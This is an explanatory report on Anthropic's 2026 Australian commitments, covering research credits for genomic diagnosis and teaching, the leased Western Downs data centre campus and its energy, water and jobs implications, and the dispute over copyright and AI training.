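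ANU's School of Computing uses its credits for teaching. According to the school's notice (ANU, 2026), student software teams were already using Claude in April, and the school planned to add a large first-year course and a new web prototyping course in the second semester. Alex Potanin, who leads this work, said the credits would give every student access regardless of their finances. The credits also mean that many future programmers will learn their trade using Anthropic's product.

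Joseph Powell's group at Garvan is working with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) to study how genetic differences cause disease in particular types of cell. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, but each type uses different genes, so a harmful variant may matter only in one type, such as a particular kind of immune cell. The group has genetic data on individual cells from tens of thousands of people, and it uses Claude to plan follow-up experiments and look for treatments.

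In an interview on Anthropic's customer page *How the Garvan Institute is changing the way it does science*, Powell said the group had worked out how about 40% of the genetic factors in disease act in individual cells. The interviewer restated this as 40% of disease *risk*, which is a different claim because some genetic factors raise risk much more than others. Powell credited Claude with speeding up the work that follows from this finding, but did not say Claude had made the finding.

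Garvan's other project is with the Centre for Population Genomics, which it runs jointly with MCRI. Daniel MacArthur, who leads the Centre, wants to automate much of the analysis needed to diagnose children with rare genetic conditions.

MCRI will also use Claude in its stem cell program to look for drug targets for childhood heart disease. In MCRI's closely related *Decoding Broken Hearts* project, researchers grow thousands of miniature heart tissues from stem cells each week, and the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco use AI to analyse the resulting data. Anthropic did not explain what Claude would add. It could plausibly combine the published research with the laboratory's results and suggest which genes to test next.

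The Curtin Institute for Data Science has the broadest plan. It will use Claude to work with more academics on projects in health, the humanities, business, law, science and engineering. Without a list of projects, outsiders will find this part of the gift the hardest to judge.

### How Claude could speed up a diagnosis

MacArthur told Anthropic that genetic disorders together affect about one in 17 Australians, and that more than half of affected families get no clear answer about the cause. Reaching an answer usually takes these steps:

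1. A laboratory reads the child's DNA, about 3 billion letters. This is now routine.
2. Ordinary software compares the DNA with a reference genome and lists the differences, of which there are millions.
3. More software removes differences that are common in healthy people or unlikely to affect a gene, leaving a short list of candidates.
4. Specialists called curators research each candidate. They look at population databases, clinical registries, published studies and computer predictions of the variant's effect.
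5. The curators classify each variant on a scale from harmless to disease-causing, and the family receives the result.
6. If there is no answer, the case may wait years for another analysis.

Step 4 is the bottleneck because each variant can take many hours and few people have the expertise. It also causes the wait in step 6. Researchers publish new disease genes every week, so the answer to a child's case may already be in the literature before anyone has had time to look for it.

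A language model can help with step 4 because much of the evidence is in prose, and its format varies between studies. MacArthur's team is building AI agents that each search one kind of source. Claude then drafts a classification for a curator to check. The team also wants the agents to keep searching after an unsuccessful test and alert curators when new evidence could explain a child's condition.

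The drafts could still contain errors that are easy to miss. Claude might confuse two variants of the same gene, or count one patient twice because two papers describe the same case. A convincing but wrong draft could be worse than none if a busy curator approves it, so curators need to be able to quickly check every claim against its source. MacArthur described such checks as part of the design.

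### What the credits would buy

At Anthropic's exchange rate, AUD $3 million is about US$2.08 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists different prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The table shows what the gift would buy at early December 2026 prices if the institutions spent all of it on one model and one task.

| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Tokens, if only read | Papers summarised | Patients analysed |
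|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US$8 / $40 | 260 billion | 1.9 million | 43,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US$4 / $20 | 520 billion | 3.9 million | 87,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | US$2 / $10 | 1,040 billion | 7.7 million | 174,000 |

The calculation for papers uses Anthropic's estimate of 125,000 tokens for a research paper in PDF form, plus 2,000 tokens for a summary. Plain text would be much cheaper. The calculation for patients assumes that each has ten candidate variants, and that the agents read 500,000 tokens and write 20,000 for each variant. That costs US$24 per patient on Opus 5.5. These assumptions about patients are only illustrative. If the agents read and wrote ten times as much, the Opus total would fall to about 8,700 patients.

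Repeating the analysis would also use up the credits faster. If agents redid the whole analysis every month, the Opus budget would cover about 7,200 patients for a year. Checking only new evidence would cost much less.

None of this involves giving Claude a whole genome. At two letters per token, a genome's 3 billion letters would cost US$6,000 to read on Opus 5.5 and would be 1,500 times too long for a single request. Ordinary software processes whole genomes better and more cheaply.

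Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, which would double every total in the table. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at US$5 and $25 in May, so the credits now buy 25% more tokens on the newest Opus model. However, Anthropic warned that models from Opus 4.7 onwards may use up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text, so the credits may not cover more text.

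### Credits compared with cash

Credits cannot pay for DNA sequencing, laboratory supplies, data storage or staff, which are often the larger costs. BiotechDispatch's *Illumina partners with the Garvan on major new genome project* reports a joint investment of $27 million in TenK10K, a Garvan project to map 50 million cells from 10,000 people. That is nine times the value of all the credits, and Powell's work with Claude probably relies on data of this kind. MacArthur's system also needs software engineers to build it and curators to check its drafts. A laboratory that cannot afford them may leave its credits unused.

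If an institution would have bought Claude anyway, credits are nearly as good as cash because they free up its own budget. They also let researchers try ideas that a grant committee might not fund.

The gift costs Anthropic less than its stated value, though how much less is not public. The company pays only for the computing, and unused credits cost it almost nothing. Anthropic's *Partnerships* shows that in October it agreed to give US government partners a 40% discount on its API. At that discount, the Australian credits would have cost a buyer AUD $1.8 million. That month, the company also committed US$150 million over three years to a US government science program, about 72 times the value of the Australian gift. Anthropic benefits from the gift's publicity, and some of the researchers may become paying customers.

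When the credits run out, a laboratory that has built its software around Claude must pay, switch to another model or stop. Moving a diagnostic tool to another model is slow because the new model will make different mistakes and the laboratory has to test the tool again. It can prepare by keeping a set of solved cases and regularly trying other companies' models on them.

Access can also end suddenly. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an American order issued on the 12th. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic said its other models were unaffected (quoted in Willison, 2026), so a laboratory using Opus could have carried on.

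Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when biologists use the most capable models, safeguards against biological weapons automatically send many biology questions to a weaker model. Researchers can apply to have these safeguards adjusted. Without an adjustment, a team may get answers from two models in one study, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

### Patient data and unpublished research

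A genome can identify a person and their relatives even without a name attached, so researchers need to know where the data goes and how long Anthropic keeps it. By default, Anthropic stores what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days, though some customers can get an exemption. Its price list includes options for processing in the United States or anywhere in the world, and neither guarantees that data stays in Australia. Cloud companies that resell Claude have their own arrangements for where data is processed, but the institutions may not be able to spend the credits with them.

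Researchers can avoid much of the problem by having Claude write software that runs on the institution's own computers, without giving Claude access to the patient files. They can also send Claude only the variant and a few symptoms. It is unclear to what extent the Australian teams do either.

Unpublished findings need protection too. In September, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had shared its research with Claude and that a discovery Anthropic credited to its AI matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. CNN reported in October that the scientist did not allege deliberate copying. But Anthropic now has its own biology laboratory and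 drug program, as iTnews' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* describes, so it may compete with the researchers it supports. The four institutions would be wise to get written terms on who can see their data and for what purpose.

### Credits for startups

Anthropic announced a separate program for Australian startups in the same week as the memorandum. Each eligible company can receive up to US$50,000 (about AUD $72,000) in API credits, along with technical resources and support. The program is for venture-backed companies working on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling or medical diagnostics.

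Anthropic gave no total budget or number of places in its notice. If 42 startups received the maximum, their credits would be worth slightly more than those of the four research institutions. The funding requirement makes it more likely that recipients can pay for staff and laboratory work, but it excludes young companies without investors, which may need the help most. The program is also an inexpensive way for Anthropic to win customers early. The number of recipients, and how many still use Claude a year after their credits run out, would give some idea of its value to both sides.

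### Judging the results

The diagnosis project is the easiest to test properly. Researchers could have curators work through solved cases with the answers hidden, using Claude on some and not on others, and compare their accuracy and the hours they spent. The cases should be newer than Claude's training data, which might otherwise contain the answers. They should also include children with no known genetic cause, to measure how often the system suggests a false one.

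The more important measure is how many unsolved cases the system helps to solve, with an accredited laboratory confirming each diagnosis. This number needs to be compared with the results of reviewing old cases without AI, which also produces some new diagnoses because medical knowledge has grown since the cases were first examined. The comparison would show how many more diagnoses Claude finds, or how much sooner it finds them.

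A long list of possible drug targets would mean little for Powell's work or the heart project until laboratory experiments confirmed some of them. Published papers are better evidence if they specify which model the team used and for what, and if outsiders can repeat the analysis. Claude Science, an application Anthropic released in June, could help with this because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), it records how it produced each result.

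The most specific progress report is from July, when Anthropic (2026) wrote that the Centre for Population Genomics "is building" the system that drafts classifications. It also acknowledged there that Claude cannot help where data is too scarce or badly organised. On the customer page, Garvan's chief scientific officer, Sarah Kummerfeld, said that Claude is widely used at the institute and that doctoral students are more productive. This is useful evidence that people are using Claude, but it doesn't show that medicine has improved.

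As of early December 2026, no confirmed diagnosis, scientific paper or independent evaluation resulting from the credits appears to be public. Eight months is a short time for medical research, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure. ANU could report on its teaching sooner, starting with how many students used Claude and whether they can still program well without it.

### AI safety research

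None of the projects Anthropic announced is about AI safety, although clause 2.2 of the memorandum mentions safety research with Australian institutions. Some of the credits may still go to safety research, since Curtin's plans are broad and Anthropic described part of the gift as support for computer science research.

Credits would suit this work well, because many safety studies consist of running thousands of conversations with a model and looking for deception, bias or dangerous advice. Studies of a model's internal workings, however, need deeper access than the programming interface provides. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), published in August, said that AI for Science had so far largely supported biology and that the company now wanted applications from other fields. Even a small grant would support a lot of research, as AUD $100,000 in credits would pay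 for Opus 5.5 to read about 17 billion tokens.

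## Data centres and energy

Anthropic had no data centre in Australia when it promised in clause 3.3 to "align its Australian operations" with the government's Expectations. In September 2026 it agreed to lease space in what would be the country's largest data centre, planned for the site of a cattle feedlot in Queensland. The local council has yet to approve the project, so the promise still applies mostly to planned operations.

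### What the government expects

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) covers five subjects:

- National interest. Operators should support national security and data sovereignty (Australian control over data), protect sensitive information and deal openly with nearby communities.
- Energy. New data centres "should not place upward pressure on energy prices". Developers should secure "new and additional" clean generation or storage to offset their demand, pay their share of the cost of power lines, use efficient equipment and help the grid at busy times.
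- Water. Developers should plan early with water utilities, communities and First Nations peoples, avoid using drinking water where possible, pay their share of the infrastructure and report how much they use.
- Jobs. Operators should create secure, well-paid work and train Australians, including through apprenticeships.
- Research and local capability. Companies that provide computing on a large scale should give Australian startups, small innovative businesses, researchers and not-for-profits access on "favourable terms". Those making major investments should also employ engineers and researchers in the country.

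The government set no limit on water use, no minimum share of clean energy and no date by which new generation must be running. Developers may offset their demand with "generation and/or storage", so one that bought only batteries could argue that it had complied, even though batteries don't generate electricity.

Because the department had consulted Anthropic on these terms, the company's endorsement was less of a concession than it might seem.

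### What force the Expectations have

The Expectations are not legally binding, as the law firm HWL Ebsworth notes in *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*, but the government will give priority to the proposals that fit them best. Energy-intensive projects that don't fit will wait longer for Commonwealth assessments, though the government did not say it would refuse them.

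This priority helps only with decisions the Commonwealth makes. Councils and state governments decide most planning applications, and the Commonwealth promised only to work with the states to bring the Expectations into their processes.

The Treasury plans to use the Expectations when it screens foreign investment, although the document itself doesn't mention this. Screening could give the Expectations more force, because the Treasurer can block a foreign investment or attach binding conditions. If the Treasurer made new clean generation a condition of approval, the developer would have a legal duty to provide it.

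The government also plans to replace the voluntary approach with mandatory standards for energy and water.

### Anthropic's promise on energy costs

Anthropic has promised to pay for grid connections and new power generation in the United States, but the memorandum does not include the same promise for Australia.

A large data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. It may need new lines and substations, and network companies normally recover much of their spending from all their customers. It also increases demand for electricity, so more expensive power stations have to run more often, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. The first problem largely disappears if the data centre's owner or tenant pays for the lines. The second is harder to solve because new generation has to start at about the same time as the data centre and produce electricity when people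 need it, including on winter evenings, when solar farms do little to lower prices.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that Anthropic will pay rent and cover "the local electricity bill" at a group of planned American sites. This may mean only the company's own bill, which any tenant would pay. The promise is valuable only if it covers costs that would otherwise fall on other customers.

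### Building a data centre and leasing one

A company that builds its own data centre buys the land, gets permission, arranges the power and owns the finished site. If it leases instead, a developer does all this with its own or its investors' money, and the company pays rent under a long contract.

In August, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) described an arrangement of the second kind. GIC, a Singaporean state investor, and funds managed by Macquarie's asset management arm will own a new business, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic will be the anchor tenant, the main customer whose rent makes a building worth financing. Theseus will start in the United States and has no announced part in the Queensland campus, but the division of roles is similar in both projects.

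The developer of a leased data centre provides most of the money for the building, so the construction cost is not a sum that Anthropic has promised to spend in Australia. The developer also applies for permission and is legally required to obey the conditions, but only Anthropic, as the tenant, has promised the Australian Government that it will follow the Expectations.

### From "exploring" to a lease

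At the signing, when Anthropic was still only "exploring investments", it called Amodei's visit the start of long-term investment in the region, according to The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says exploring Australia data centre investments*. It gave no place, sum or date. The company was thinking on a very large scale, however. State government emails show that it was interested in up to 5 gigawatts in New South Wales alone, about three times the capacity of all Australia's data centres, according to the USSC, the United States Studies Centre. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large power station.)

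In July, The Australian Financial Review obtained confidential tender documents showing that Anthropic wanted a long-term partner to deliver a campus of more than 1.4 gigawatts, with at least 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2027, according to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026). Belinda Dennett, head of the industry group Data Centres Australia, called this "a significant step-change in demand" in Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’*. The capacity nearly matched that of the entire existing Australian industry. She also warned that the investment might not go ahead, because it depended on reliable energy, fast grid connections and planning approval.

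The US$15 billion proposal dates from the same month. Some reports presented it as an investment by Anthropic, which reportedly linked it to copyright certainty. But 钛媒体's *Anthropic拟在澳大利亚布局1.4GW数据中心算力*, a news item from a Chinese technology site, gives US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) as the cost of building the 1.4 gigawatts. If this is right, the search and the proposal were the same project, so adding them together would count it twice. If Anthropic leased the campus, a developer would pay much of the US$15 billion.

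The lease followed on 16 September. Queensland premier David Crisafulli told the state parliament that Anthropic had signed a "historic agreement for their first Australian data centre" (Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*, 2026). The campus is close in size to the one Anthropic had sought, so the lease probably resulted from the July search, though neither company appears to have confirmed this.

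### The Western Downs Digital Park

The campus is at Kogan in the Western Downs, about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane, though news reports often place it near the city. Its developer, the Singapore-based company Zerra DC, applied for permission through a project company, WDDP Pty Ltd. According to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), the Wambo Cattle Company owns the land and agreed to the application. Anthropic is a tenant. AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) called the project a $32 million joint venture between Zerra and Anthropic, but other reports describe a lease and a cost of about AUD 32 billion.

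The project's cost is uncertain. The economic assessment in the planning application puts construction at AUD $14.5 billion before tax, while *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West* (Craze, 2026) gives a total of AUD $31.9 billion. The larger figure may include equipment that the smaller one leaves out.

Anthropic's share of the campus is not publicly known. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, summarised a Reuters report that the lease "covers" a campus with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts. That figure is for the whole site, and Anthropic's share may be smaller. Reuters later called the company the anchor tenant, so there may be room for other tenants.

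The first part could open in 2027, but the application assumes four to six years of construction in four stages, so the whole campus is unlikely to be ready before the early 2030s. Anthropic's reported aim of having 1 gigawatt by the end of 2027 looks very hard to meet at this site. One of Reuters' sources said the company would use the campus for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests), not to train new ones.

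The power supply is also unsettled. Kanchwala reported that Zerra was expected to buy renewable energy and pay for its own grid connection. But Howland (2026) reported in *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* that Zerra has not ruled out building a gas power station on the site. The land is next to the coal-fired Kogan Creek power station and close to several gas-fired ones, with a major substation about 600 metres away. Zerra's application describes a phased plan to combine electricity from nearby power stations with supply from the wider grid.

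State policy favours coal and gas. In August, Albanese made concessions to Queensland and the Northern Territory in a dispute over renewable power for data centres (Information Age, 2026, *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan*). The settlement lets both use gas and coal (MacroBusiness, 2026, *Data centre power peace breaks out, but will you pay?*). A month later, Queensland's premier was still "firm" on using these fuels for new data centres (Hannam, 2026, *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas*). Anthropic's commitment is unchanged, because the Expectations it agreed to follow call for clean energy.

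### How much electricity?

The 2.16-gigawatt figure corresponds to six buildings with 360 megawatts of computers each, a design described in an engineering report attached to the application. Most of the application describes only four such buildings, or 1.44 gigawatts. The report gives the six-building design a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes (about 3.24 gigawatts), including cooling and other equipment. W.media asked the planning consultants whether the larger design was a future expansion or a mistake.

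The 2.16 gigawatts could be either the demand of the computers in six buildings or the total demand of four buildings. In the six-building design, total demand is 1.5 times the demand of the computers. Applying the same ratio to the 1.44 gigawatts needed by the computers in four buildings also gives 2.16 gigawatts. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives 2.16 gigawatts as the peak for four buildings, which makes sense only if it includes cooling.

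A constant draw of 2.16 gigawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to about 18,900 gigawatt-hours, or 18.9 terawatt-hours.

MacroBusiness estimates that the campus could use up to 47 gigawatt-hours a day, about a quarter of Queensland's current consumption. This implies that the state uses roughly 69 terawatt-hours a year. The table uses this figure and Australia's total generation of roughly 280 terawatt-hours a year.

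| Capacity | Gigawatts | Terawatt-hours a year at full power | Compared with Queensland's use | Compared with national generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported search in July | 1.4 | 12.3 | 18% | 4% |
| Computers in the four proposed buildings | 1.44 | 12.6 | 18% | 5% |
| The reported campus capacity | 2.16 | 18.9 | 27% | 7% |
| Total demand of the six-building design | 3.24 | 28.4 | 41% | 10% |

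Only the first row is about Anthropic alone, and it shows what the company was looking for, not what it leased. If Anthropic leased only one 360-megawatt building, its computers would use at most 3.2 terawatt-hours a year.

These figures are upper limits because data centres rarely run at full power all year. Existing centres use about 2% of the electricity from Australia's grid, according to the USSC. Even 2% of all national generation would be 5.6 terawatt-hours, less than half of what an industry with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity would use in a year at full power. An AI campus would probably run closer to full power than an ordinary data centre does, but not at full power every hour.

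Greenpeace said the campus would use more energy than six million homes. That figure is about right for the six-building design at full power, if a home uses 4.7 megawatt-hours a year. On the same assumption, the computers in the four proposed buildings would use as much energy as 2.7 million homes.

### What has happened since September

The project had received only five objections in a month by the time Anthropic was named as its tenant, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). When submissions closed on 11 November, 595 submissions opposed the project or asked for a delay, two supported it and one was neutral. Howland gives a slightly different count, with 625 of 627 opposing it or seeking delays.

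A petition against the data centre gathered almost 25,000 signatures. The submissions are strong evidence of organised opposition but weaker evidence of what local residents think, because only about a third came from people living within 200 kilometres, and people who object to a project are more likely to write in than people who don't mind it.

The project cleared its federal environmental check on 25 November, according to *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026). After two months, the National Environmental Protection Agency found that the project was "unlikely to have a significant impact on matters of national environmental ...". This finding is narrower than the "approval" described in several reports. It covers only a fixed list of matters, which includes threatened species and World Heritage sites but not electricity prices. It is unclear whether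 the agency gave the project priority under the Expectations.

Two days later Jarrod Bleijie, Queensland's deputy premier, ordered the council to delay its decision by 60 days, until late January 2027. He wanted more time to assess the effects on the economy and the environment, including electricity supply and water security. The mayor, Andrew Smith, supported the delay, although in September AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026) had described the council as keen to press ahead. Zerra and Anthropic also welcomed the delay in a joint statement and said they were confident they would keep working with the state and the council.

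The project also needed approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the Treasurer, according to 李's *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, a September article on a Chinese financial news site. No decision appears to be public. On 5 December, campaigners in Sydney called for a nationwide pause on new data centre approvals, according to AAP's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026).

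### The lease against the Expectations

The Expectations apply to new developments, so they cover the campus regardless of who rents it. Clause 3.3 may not cover it, because the memorandum does not define "operations". But relying on that gap would be awkward for Anthropic, which supports the Expectations, and the joint statement with Zerra suggests that Anthropic accepts some responsibility for the project.

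| Expectation | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing openly with the community | Zerra promised more consultation and a report on changes | Which changes it will make |
| National interest and data sovereignty | The campus would run Claude in Australia | Whether it would mainly serve Australian customers |
| No upward pressure on energy prices | Zerra would reportedly pay for its grid connection | Who would pay for upgrades further away; any estimate of the effect on prices |
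| New and additional clean energy or storage | Zerra would reportedly buy renewable energy; it has not ruled out gas on site | Which wind or solar farms, whether they are new, and when they would start |
| Reducing demand at busy times | The plans include batteries | Whether the campus would use less power when the grid is short |
| Careful use of water | Mainly air cooling, rainwater and recycled water | The source of water for construction; whether Zerra would publish its use |
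| Jobs and training | Zerra's consultants forecast jobs in construction and operation | The number of apprentices and local hires |
| Computing for local firms and researchers | Anthropic's separate gifts of API credits | Whether anyone would get access to the campus itself on favourable terms |
| Engineers and researchers in Australia | Anthropic has a Sydney office, which first hired for sales and external affairs | How many technical staff it employs there |

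On this evidence, the project has not clearly failed any of the Expectations or clearly met any in full. The energy entries matter most. A contract to buy renewable energy does not by itself satisfy the Expectations, because the energy may come from an existing wind farm, whose previous customers would then have to find power elsewhere. Building enough new generation would be a major project in itself. Wind farms average about a third of their maximum output, so matching 1.44 gigawatts over a year would take about 4.3 gigawatts of new turbines.

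Anthropic could settle several of the unknowns by disclosing how much capacity it has leased, whether the lease requires new clean generation, and who pays if that generation is late. It could do this without publishing the rent or other sensitive terms.

### Power prices

Greenpeace argues that the campus will raise electricity prices for everyone else because it will run on coal and gas. Crisafulli responded to such concerns by saying that the deal would add energy to the grid, and Bleijie said that Queensland wants data centres that help lower power prices. Zerra's planning documents describe the Western Downs as a region that produces more energy than it needs.

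The regional surplus is a weak answer because customers elsewhere already use that electricity, and other power stations would have to replace whatever the campus takes. The claim about lower prices has some merit, because a big customer shares the fixed cost of existing power lines. But this works only where the lines have spare capacity, and a rise in the wholesale price could easily outweigh the saving. If that price rose by AUD $5 per megawatt-hour, Queensland's customers, who use 69 terawatt-hours a year, would pay about AUD $345 million more annually.

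Such an effect would be hard to measure afterwards, because weather, fuel costs and power station breakdowns also move prices. The state could publish an independent estimate of the effect, with and without new generation, before the council decides. The delay until January gives it some time to do this.

### Water

Water use is a common objection, and a reasonable concern for farmers in a dry region. The campus appears likely to use little water once it is running, because it would mostly use air for cooling and circulate the same water in closed loops. According to w.media, each finished building would need about 16.5 kilolitres a day, so four would need 66. Craze gives 16.5 kilolitres for the entire campus. Even the higher figure is far below the 960 kilolitres a day that the feedlot's 24,000 cattle would need if each drank 40 litres.

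Construction would use much more water than normal operation. Zerra's consultants estimate up to 522 kilolitres a day, and filling and flushing the cooling system would need another 26.9 megalitres for each building. For four buildings, that one-off amount is more than the site would use in four years of normal operation. The nearest water main is about 15 kilometres away, so the council needs to know where this water would come from in a drought. Air cooling also tends to use more electricity than evaporative cooling, particularly in hot weather, which makes the power problem slightly worse.

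### Jobs

The main objections that Reuters lists are water, electricity, noise, road damage and housing. Critics of data centres also often complain that they employ few people once construction ends. Zerra and Anthropic promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". The economic assessment forecasts 1,500 direct jobs during construction and about 1,400 permanent jobs on the site, along with 2,100 indirect jobs elsewhere.

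If the forecast is right, the campus would be a large employer for a rural area, though its full cost of AUD $31.9 billion would come to almost AUD $23 million per permanent job. Construction workers would live in a temporary village for up to 1,500 people, which should relieve some of the pressure on local housing.

But the traffic forecast in the same application does not match the forecast of 1,400 permanent jobs. It gives the finished campus 86 car and light vehicle movements and four bus movements a day. Each vehicle arrives and leaves, so that is 43 cars and two buses. Even with four people in every car and 50 on each bus, they would bring fewer than 300 workers. Shift work means that not everybody works on the same day, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. Either the campus would employ far fewer people on site than the economic assessment suggests, or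 there would be much more traffic than residents have been led to expect. The council should ask Zerra which forecast is wrong.

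## The dispute over copyright and AI training

The memorandum does not mention copyright, although Anthropic and the government discussed it during the negotiations. The closest provision is clause 1.3, which commits Anthropic to upholding Australia's laws and values. Those laws include the Copyright Act 1968, which makes it hard to train a frontier model in Australia.

Emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources show how closely the two subjects were linked. In November 2025 Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary, followed up a conversation about a "collaborative arrangement" with an email that explained the Attorney-General's copyright consultation and named an official to contact. The department blacked out the recipient's name, but the recipient was almost certainly somebody at Anthropic. On 24 March 2026, a week before the signing, Anthropic wrote that its copyright and data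 centre staff would be coming to Australia and asked who wanted to meet them. Writer welcomed a meeting on copyright and offered to invite the Attorney-General's Department.

The two sides probably left copyright out of the memorandum because they had not agreed on it. It was also not for Ayres and Charlton to settle, since the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, is responsible for copyright law.

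### Why the place of training matters

To train a model, a developer downloads and stores an enormous number of books, articles, songs and web pages, then runs them through the model. Downloading and storing a work both involve copying it, which Australian law generally reserves for the copyright owner. *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, explains that copying works for training without authorisation infringes copyright in most circumstances. The United States has a broad "fair use" exception that may permit such copying, but Australia does not.

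Training in Australia is still legal if the developer has licences. Getting enough of them is difficult because almost everybody who has written a blog post or uploaded a photograph owns a copyright.

Copyright law mostly applies where the copying happens, so if Anthropic trains Claude in the United States on an Australian novel, American law determines whether it needed permission. Australian law would apply to training in Australia on an American novel, because Australia protects foreign works under international treaties. The dispute is therefore about where companies train their models as well as whether they pay Australian artists, and it matters to publishers worldwide.

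Inference, or running a finished model, raises different copyright questions from training. A company can install Claude in an Australian data centre without moving the training data there, so it would not normally need to license a large collection of works first. A court might still have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it, or who is liable when an answer reproduces a newspaper article.

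Artists could argue that training AI overseas on Australian work without paying for it goes against the undefined "values" in clause 1.3, but the clause gives them no way to prove it.

### The exception that the government ruled out

In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which gives the government independent economic advice, suggested a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy works to train AI without the owners' permission. Artists and media companies objected strongly, and on 26 October the government ruled out the exception. Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025) reports that the government would instead discuss paid collective licensing with its Copyright and AI Reference Group, a panel of interested organisations. The group would also consider cheaper ways to enforce copyright, which could include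 a small-claims forum, according to the law firm Mallesons.

The Attorney-General's Department then consulted on whether to keep voluntary licensing or adopt one of two collective schemes, under which AI companies would pay but would not need permission from each copyright owner. It received 57 submissions. According to the Australian Treasury's brief for Chalmers, Anthropic was not in the reference group and had made no submission. The company preferred to raise the matter directly with ministers and officials, which was legitimate but gave its opponents less to respond to.

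Ministers differed in how they spoke about copyright. In the week before Amodei's visit, Charlton said that copyright laws were "not working" in the age of AI and that copyright holders should be compensated. Rowland told people from the affected industries that the government had no plans to weaken copyright protection, according to *Labor Split Over Renewed Push for AI*. Both could be right, because a government can change a law without weakening it, but AI companies and artists could each find a minister who seemed to agree with them.

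### Amodei's statement in Canberra

On 1 April 2026, the day of the signing, the government published its response to a Senate inquiry on AI. It repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, as Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) records.

Amodei discussed copyright at Parliament House the same day. *Anthropic Boss Makes Big Call on Australian Copyright Dispute* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that he wanted to discuss an arrangement that would leave everybody better off, and that he said Anthropic was not there to "try and convince you to change your mind on this". He accepted that rights holders had "legitimate claims" but did not think copyright could solve all the economic problems that AI might cause. He argued that growth from AI would leave more to share.

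Annabelle Herd, chief executive of the recording industry body ARIA, did not believe him. She said Anthropic was pushing for a "sweetheart deal" with the government that would cut out rights holders, and told the company to negotiate licences instead. Other AI companies had already done so, but Anthropic had not yet made individual licensing deals, according to Armstrong.

### What the Treasurer's briefing says

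The Treasury's brief for Chalmers, dated 30 March, became public in July. According to *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*, an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, officials wrote that Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform". They also wrote that Anthropic would say its investment in "AI model development capability and associated infrastructure, like data centres" was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

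The officials wrote both passages before the meeting. The passages are good evidence of what the Treasury expected to hear, but they are not a record of what Amodei said. Sellitto's email of 17 March requesting the meeting does not mention copyright. The Treasury may have learned of Anthropic's interest in the issue in a later conversation or from another department.

The brief is also more specific than many reports about it. The investment that depended on copyright was in "model development", meaning training, and the related infrastructure. Anthropic wanted "certainty over their liability to rights holders", including a "long tail" of small owners whom it said it could not easily find and pay. Officials did not endorse this argument, writing only that the company would "purport" that the long tail existed. According to The Lawyer Mag, Anthropic was not asking for an outright exemption.

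Amodei's statement is consistent with the brief if "this" meant the decision to rule out an exception, but not if it meant copyright law in general, because the brief describes a company that wanted reform. His audience could easily have thought he meant copyright law in general.

The Australian Treasury advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating with large rights holders under the existing law. It also disputed the company's claim that American law was settled in favour of AI developers. There were 81 American lawsuits about AI and copyright in February 2026. The White House had said in March that it thought training was lawful but would leave the question to the courts. Britain had just dropped its preference for a copyright exception with an opt-out.

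Both sides can find support in a US lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic. The judge found that training on lawfully acquired books did not infringe copyright, but that using pirated copies did. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the case, or about US$3,000 for each of 500,000 books.

### The case for changing the law

Anthropic's most persuasive argument is that an AI company can negotiate with News Corp or a record label, but not separately with the owner of every web page. Even a company willing to pay every owner would have trouble finding them all, and any it missed could sue. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money for content if there was a simple system for making overall deals.

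The data centre industry was more concerned about speed. In February, Mizen and McGuire (2026) reported that data centre owners had warned of losing meaningful AI investment unless copyright rules changed quickly. A newspaper article attached to the Treasury's brief mentioned private warnings that the opportunity could disappear within 18 months. Such warnings are hard to check, and the companies making them benefit when a government acts quickly.

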